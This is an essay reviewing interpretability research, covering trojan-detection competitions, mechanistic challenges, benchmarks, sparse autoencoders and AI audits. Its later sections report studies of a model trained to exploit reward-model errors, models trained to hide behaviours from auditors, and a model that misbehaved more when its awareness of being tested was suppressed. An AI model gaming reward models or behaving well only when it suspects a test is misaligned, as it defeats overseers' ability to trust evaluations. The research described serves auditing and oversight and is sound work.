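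*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry set a new record on the twelve trojans, though style trojans remained hard to identify. Competitors could also look for four secret trojans in the same network, knowing only which class each one made the network predict. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of five entries, two identified all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

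### Two networks with a secret rule

In February 2023, Casper posed two challenges that tested a more ambitious kind of explanation. He made up two rules for labelling data, trained a toy network on each, and asked others to recover the rules by studying the networks. Because he set the problems, researchers could not pick ones that suited their methods. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn attempted both, spending about 24 working hours on each before writing up their results.

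One network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper's rule put images that were very similar or very dissimilar to a particular picture of a "1" in one class, and all other images in the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, found 48 neurons that detected the "1", 31 that detected its negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. From this they derived a rule that agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

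Their first test of the explanation misled them. They tried to switch off the detectors for the negative by setting their activations to zero, and the network then put almost every image in the same class. These neurons' resting contribution was below zero, so setting them to zero had the same effect as a detection. When the researchers instead set each neuron to its lowest activation, the results matched their predictions. Without the detectors for the negative, the network performed at chance level on images that resembled the negative, while its performance barely changed on those that resembled the "1".

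Their strictest test was causal scrubbing. They replaced each neuron's activation with its activation for another image, chosen so that the network's answer should stay the same if the explanation was right. The answer stayed the same for 93–94% of images. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability, but regretted publishing the picture of the "1" as a hint, which had helped someone else find the rule by playing with the network, without any mechanistic analysis.

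The other network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes. Casper's rule was a short program with square roots and remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover it, and argued that nobody could because the network had never learned it. They said the network had mostly memorised the pattern of answers in compressed form and filled in the gaps from nearby points. It applied two learned filters to each pair and gave one of the two answers only if the pair passed both. Causal scrubbing again preserved about 94% of the answers.

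Casper accepted this as a solution "with an asterisk" and concluded that if networks often interpolate between examples instead of learning neat programs, even an excellent account of a network may teach people little about its task. The solvers didn't consider this a failure, because they had set out to understand the network and had largely done so.

*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2*, by a different author, explains the same transformer differently and argues that it did learn a coherent algorithm. In this account, if the possible pairs form a grid, with the first number choosing the row, the network classifies each row by a few simple patterns, such as one answer on the left and the other on the right. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match the network's answers in 98.7% of cases. The accounts also disagree about attention. Heimersheim and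 Hobbhahn had replaced all attention patterns with their averages, which preserved 92.9% of the answers, and they expected nothing interesting in the rest. The later analysis left two of the eight attention heads intact and preserved 98.9%. Its author concedes that the proposed mechanism has not been independently validated.

These explanations may be partly compatible, since a network could use row patterns and still find the boundaries by interpolation. But each reproduces more than 90% of the network's answers, so a high match does not show that an explanation is the right one or the only one. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well. Here, one could look for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different answers.

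### Benchmarks for language models

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods on language models without planting flaws. One track tests whether methods can find the subnetwork that performs a task. The other tests whether they can find where a model represents a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one in a sum. *MIB* includes two of its four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two, both multiple-choice question sets, because nobody had. It warns that if everyone keeps working on the same tasks, methods may improve only on those. Including unstudied tasks partly answers the survey's complaint about cherry-picking.

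Methods that learned from labeled examples were best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's representations. *MIB* treats the spread between methods as a sign that the benchmark can distinguish them. The autoencoder result is evidence against using autoencoders to locate variables that researchers have already defined. It is weaker evidence about their other purpose, finding features that nobody has thought to define.

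*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark became a public competition in which teams test their methods under the same conditions. This addresses Casper's complaint that ad hoc evaluation lets researchers choose tests that flatter their methods. But a high score doesn't earn the survey's top grade, because it shows that a method can locate a subnetwork or a variable without showing a use for it.

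### Are planted flaws too easy?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. In the trojan benchmark, the researchers deliberately chose triggers that people could recognise and describe. Participants knew that the network had a flaw, which class it produced, and that the trigger was one of eight options, whereas an engineer with a real network knows none of this. Casper and colleagues accept that real flaws may not resemble trojans, and call the benchmark a "basic sanity check".

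The competition strengthens the objection. Both entries that identified all four secret trojans compared the network with a clean one. One, by Angus Nicolson, turned the names of concepts into directions in the network's latent representations and looked for concepts that affected a class in the trojaned network but not in the clean one. This comparison works well when an attacker has tampered with a known model, but if a flaw arose in ordinary training, there may be no clean copy to compare.

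How often a flaw fools a network is a poor guide to how easy the flaw is to find. According to the competition report, the style trojans fooled the network in 82–100% of cases and the four natural-feature trojans that were not secret in only 31–43%, yet people could find the natural features and not the styles. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be bad at styles, or that styles may be too hard for untrained people to recognise. If flaws that nobody planted are more like styles than like natural features such as forks, the good results on natural features will not carry over to them.

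Researchers have also used interpretability tools to find flaws that nobody planted, such as unexpected combinations of features that make an image classifier fail. These flaws are more realistic than planted ones, and anyone can verify them by showing the classifier a picture that combines those features. But researchers can count how many flaws the tools missed only when the flaws were planted.

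## Whether interpretability is useful to engineers: the verdict and the dispute since

The July and September 2022 versions of "Toward Transparent AI" call for tools that diagnose faults, benchmarks and work on robustness, without passing a harsh verdict on the field. In December 2022, Räuker and colleagues added to the abstract that the status quo in interpretability research is "largely unproductive", and they repeated the phrase near the end. In August 2023, they softened the closing passage but left the abstract unchanged.

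The December text of "Toward Transparent AI" is also less critical in places. It says that a number of techniques have proven useful for practical insights and debugging, and cites examples. Researchers had used dissection and its successors to discover undesirable biases in networks, edited language models to change a learned fact, and used Shapley values to identify neurons whose removal would make a network less biased. A field can have such successes and still be largely unproductive if most of its papers produce none. This is probably what the paper means, but it does not count the successes.

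How useful interpretability is depends on its purpose. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper welcomed its use in settling legal accountability but did not expect that use to matter most for safety. Safety requires people to find and fix faults in AI systems, so a good method should help them do this at least as well as simpler methods do. Few methods had met this standard by 2022, and "Toward Transparent AI" concludes that researchers should aim to meet it.

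"Toward Transparent AI" also calls for methods that work on the large networks people use. It cites capsule networks, in which each group of neurons is supposed to represent one feature, as a cautionary example. These networks are easier to interpret and performed impressively on handwritten digits, but they had not become competitive on anything harder than CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs.

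### Two ways to fix a classifier

Casper took the argument further in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, where he spoke only for himself. Its second post, *EIS II*, opens with a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when users found that Google's image software often labeled black people as gorillas.

In the parable, a researcher called Alice identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. Someone else edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, but the hypothesis is imperfect, and the network now labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that few black people appear in it. He suggests retraining on more representative data, which mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

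Casper concludes that engineers should judge both solutions by the same standard. He regards interpretability tools as interchangeable with anything else that helps people understand or improve a model, including a test score or examining the dataset. This goes further than the survey, which treated inner methods as a separate category.

The parable explains the standard, but it is not evidence of how often Alice's approach fails, because Casper made up her result. Google did not adopt Bob's solution either. One reader pointed out that, as of 2018, the company had stopped its software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That was cruder than retraining, but it did not require anyone to understand the network.

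Another reader compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were promising but worse than petrol cars in every other respect. People judged them more gently, and the cars eventually became impressive. The comparison is a good reason not to abandon a method just because it performs worse than the alternatives today, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the weaker methods deserve more time.

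### The case against mechanistic research

Casper made four charges against mechanistic research in the AI safety community. One was cherry-picking, which the survey had already criticised. Another was that researchers tended to study toy problems that a simple program could solve, which made it easy to guess what the network might be doing. But developers use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program, and Casper expected dangerous failures to have less obvious causes.

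He complained that mechanistic research was hard to scale because it relied on human experts for the hardest part, coming up with hypotheses. To automate that step, a computer would have to work out a program from a network's weights and behaviour, and related problems in computer science have proved difficult. Finally, he said that mechanistic research had not produced tools that engineers would choose over existing ones for a real problem.

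Casper found the explanations in the papers he criticised fairly compelling, and thought a few left little room for doubt. But he warned against making too much of a subnetwork that performs a task. Researchers can take a network with random weights that cannot perform a task, delete the weights that don't help, and get a subnetwork that can. A subnetwork that works in isolation may therefore not be the mechanism that the whole network uses.

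Many researchers defend exploratory work by arguing that somebody has to find out what happens inside networks before anyone can build good tools. Casper agrees, and says that engineers do such work too, but he objects that it takes up most of the field's effort. He also asks researchers to explain how their exploration could lead to something practical. If the explanation depends on further work that nobody is doing, he thinks somebody should start doing it.

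Others hope to use mechanisms for verification, meaning an argument that a model will always or never do something, which tests alone cannot establish. Casper replies that such arguments are hard to make rigorous. Formal methods for neural networks already exist, but engineers do not ordinarily use them. Networks also behave unexpectedly after changes to the input that people cannot see. An explanation that overlooks these changes cannot support a guarantee, though it could still make engineers more confident about ordinary inputs.

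In a stronger defence of inner methods in the survey, Räuker and colleagues point out that people cannot, by definition, discover that a model is deceptive from its behaviour in deployment alone. Inner methods could examine the parts of the network responsible for the deception. Casper answers that many serious harms involve no deception, and that explaining mechanisms is not the only way to deal with those that do. He considers a deceptive model similar to one with a trojan, since both misbehave in response to a trigger that developers are unlikely to find. Developers could use latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations to provoke misbehaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. This acts on the network's internals without requiring anyone to understand them.

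Casper concluded that automating the generation of hypotheses was the only mechanistic interpretability work the safety community should prioritise. A reader thought full automation was too strict a requirement, because human insight is so useful, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow very slowly with the size of the network, for instance logarithmically. Going from a million neurons to a billion would then take only 1.5 times as much labour, since the base-10 logarithms are 6 and 9.

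AI systems have since taken over much of this labour. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports that models such as Claude and Gemini already do interpretability research when instructed. The field suits them because they can run the experiments entirely on computers and test causal claims directly. In Tan's account, the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing the results and deciding whether to trust them. Tan's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments replicate, and whether its findings generalise. Casper's complaint about scaling is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, but more hypotheses also create more work for whoever tests them.

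### Ten predictions about sparse autoencoders

In May 2024, Casper listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might accomplish and gave each a probability. When the paper appeared, he judged that it had accomplished three. He also scored the paper in *EIS XIII* (2024). For each item he had given probability *p*, he added 1 − *p* points if the paper accomplished it and subtracted *p* points if it did not. The total was −0.74.

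This score equals the number of accomplishments minus the sum of the probabilities. Casper's probabilities therefore added up to 3.74, and the paper fell short of that total by less than one accomplishment. By his own grading, the paper achieved exactly the accomplishments he had considered more likely than not, so he forecast it well. But the score only weakly supports his statement that the paper underperformed.

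Casper's more important criticism was that Anthropic's researchers had not shown that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. They had found features related to safety, which he accepted as a proof of concept.

One reader asked whether the paper's steering experiments, which changed the model's behaviour by altering its features, counted as a practical task. Casper doubted it for two reasons. The researchers had not chosen the changes in advance, so they could demonstrate whichever ones their features made easy. They had also not compared steering with fine-tuning or other established ways of changing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be awkward, because an autoencoder requires a lot of computing before anyone can use it.

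Another reader raised a problem with using features as alarms. The paper described one feature as representing the danger of an uncontrollable AI, but the reader found clearly relevant texts among its weakest activations, including a line about machines programmed to destroy all other technology. An alarm would have to go off at almost any activation to catch such texts. The reader admitted to picking the example by hand, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

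Some readers defended the paper's priorities because nobody had known whether the method would work on large models, and outsiders could not run that experiment but could run some of the missing tests later. This is a good reason to publish the result, but it doesn't show that autoencoders are better than the alternatives.

Casper also began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was "safety washing", work that improves a company's reputation more than it improves safety. He worried about its effect on policy. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK Parliament that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's opacity, and had repeated the claim in a letter to President Biden. Readers replied that the firm was responsible for its own false statements, and that Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much they still did not understand. Casper called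 these points basically fair, but still thought sweeping claims in the papers encouraged the misconception. His complaint about missing comparisons does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

The post cites the survey as one of several works since 2016 that called for interpretability to be practically useful. Casper co-wrote the survey and presents the demand as an old one, so the citation is not evidence that the survey changed other people's minds.

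In a later post, Casper found at least one piece of research that barely qualified as "useful engineering", which he defined as doing a task better with interpretability than with other techniques. He knew of none that clearly reduced risks more than it advanced AI's capabilities. He particularly praised a 2023 study of AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human. The researchers extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to skilled players, which would have been hard to do any other way. This is a practical success for microscope AI, though it did not involve finding or fixing a fault.

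### Pragmatic and actionable interpretability

Others shared Casper's doubts. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum debate from December 2023, the sceptical opening position was that current work was far from useful and explained little of how well models perform. It came with the caveat that a new field can slowly become powerful, so confident predictions of failure would be premature.

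In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results on sparse autoencoders. Simple probes on the model's activations detected harmful requests, including kinds missing from the training data, better than classifiers built on autoencoder features, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. Its members had hoped that autoencoders would split a model completely into clearly represented concepts and reveal ones that nobody had thought to look for. They still considered autoencoders promising for finding such unexpected concepts, and autoencoders can suggest hypotheses during a first look at a model.

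Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but now regarded mechanistic interpretability as one useful tool among many. His expectations had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Later that year, his team described its approach as "pragmatic", meaning that researchers start with a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure their progress on it. The survey recommended something similar, though this alone does not show that it influenced the team.

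Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in a 2025 essay that called the quest for mechanistic interpretability misguided. They argued that a large model may be too complex for any explanation to be both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to start with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as scientists study the weather without following every molecule. Their objection is serious for explaining a whole model but weaker for explaining one fault, because an engineer may be able to fix a spam filter that ignores links without understanding everything else it does.

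Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 for much more interpretability research, with the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He also described problems with opacity that have little to do with finding faults. Companies cannot use AI for some decisions because the law requires an explanation. Models predict patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists struggle to understand, so the predictions may add little to biological knowledge. These are practical reasons to want explanations, but they do not show that the available methods provide good ones.

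Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, objects to dismissing the whole field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he recalls that researchers once considered text generation a niche topic, and that reinforcement learning suddenly went from very unfashionable to very popular in 2022. He worries that people will be steered away from topics that later turn out to matter, and recommends judging interpretability claim by claim. This approach is compatible with much of Casper's criticism. For example, one can reject the claim that autoencoders are the best way to detect harmful requests and still use them to look for unfamiliar concepts.

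Researchers who call for "actionable" interpretability want explanations that help people decide what to do. "Toward Transparent AI" used the same word in 2022, when it called for benchmarks that measure whether methods produce "valid, actionable insights". *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a system that would generate and test hypotheses about a model, let human experts intervene, and predict the side effects of each intervention. With such a prediction, Alice's colleague might have known that the edit would make the network mislabel gorillas. The planned applications include checking whether a model's written reasoning matches its actual reasoning and predicting which abilities will emerge during training. Because the agenda sets out experiments still to be run, it is better evidence that the idea is promising than that it works.

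### What interpretability adds to an audit

Casper criticized existing tools but still thought a model's internals were important. In a 2024 paper on AI audits, he and his co-authors argued that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot examine it rigorously. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can design stronger attacks, interpret the model's computations, and fine-tune it to check for hidden abilities. Casper and his co-authors also wanted auditors to have information about how developers built the model, including its training data.

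*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers taught a language model about 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of earning high scores from reward models. Four teams that did not know about this objective investigated the model, and three discovered it. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data.

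Casper welcomed the study as a new proof of concept for useful interpretability. But the three successful teams were also the ones with access to the training data, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. Much of the teams' success may have come from Bob's approach of looking at the data.

In a larger experiment, researchers built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and had AI agents investigate them with 13 different sets of tools. The most successful agents used black-box tools, which helped them question the models but did not show them any internals. Interpretability tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. When the researchers used example conversations instead, or trained the models more thoroughly to hide the behaviour, tools that had helped on the easier models often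 made the agents do worse.

Part of the problem was that agents did not always make good use of a tool's output, even when it included an accurate hypothesis about the hidden behaviour. Better agents might get more out of the same tools. For now, this experiment supports Casper's warning against assuming that a method is better because it uses the model's internals.

Inner methods have a clearer advantage when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations related to this recognition and suppressed them during some tests. The model then misbehaved more often in some cases. It had behaved well in ordinary tests, but those tests could not measure how much its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. The increase in misbehaviour is only a rough measure of that dependence, because suppressing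 a representation can also disturb other parts of a model's reasoning. The experiment still gave the developers reason to trust their ordinary test results less.
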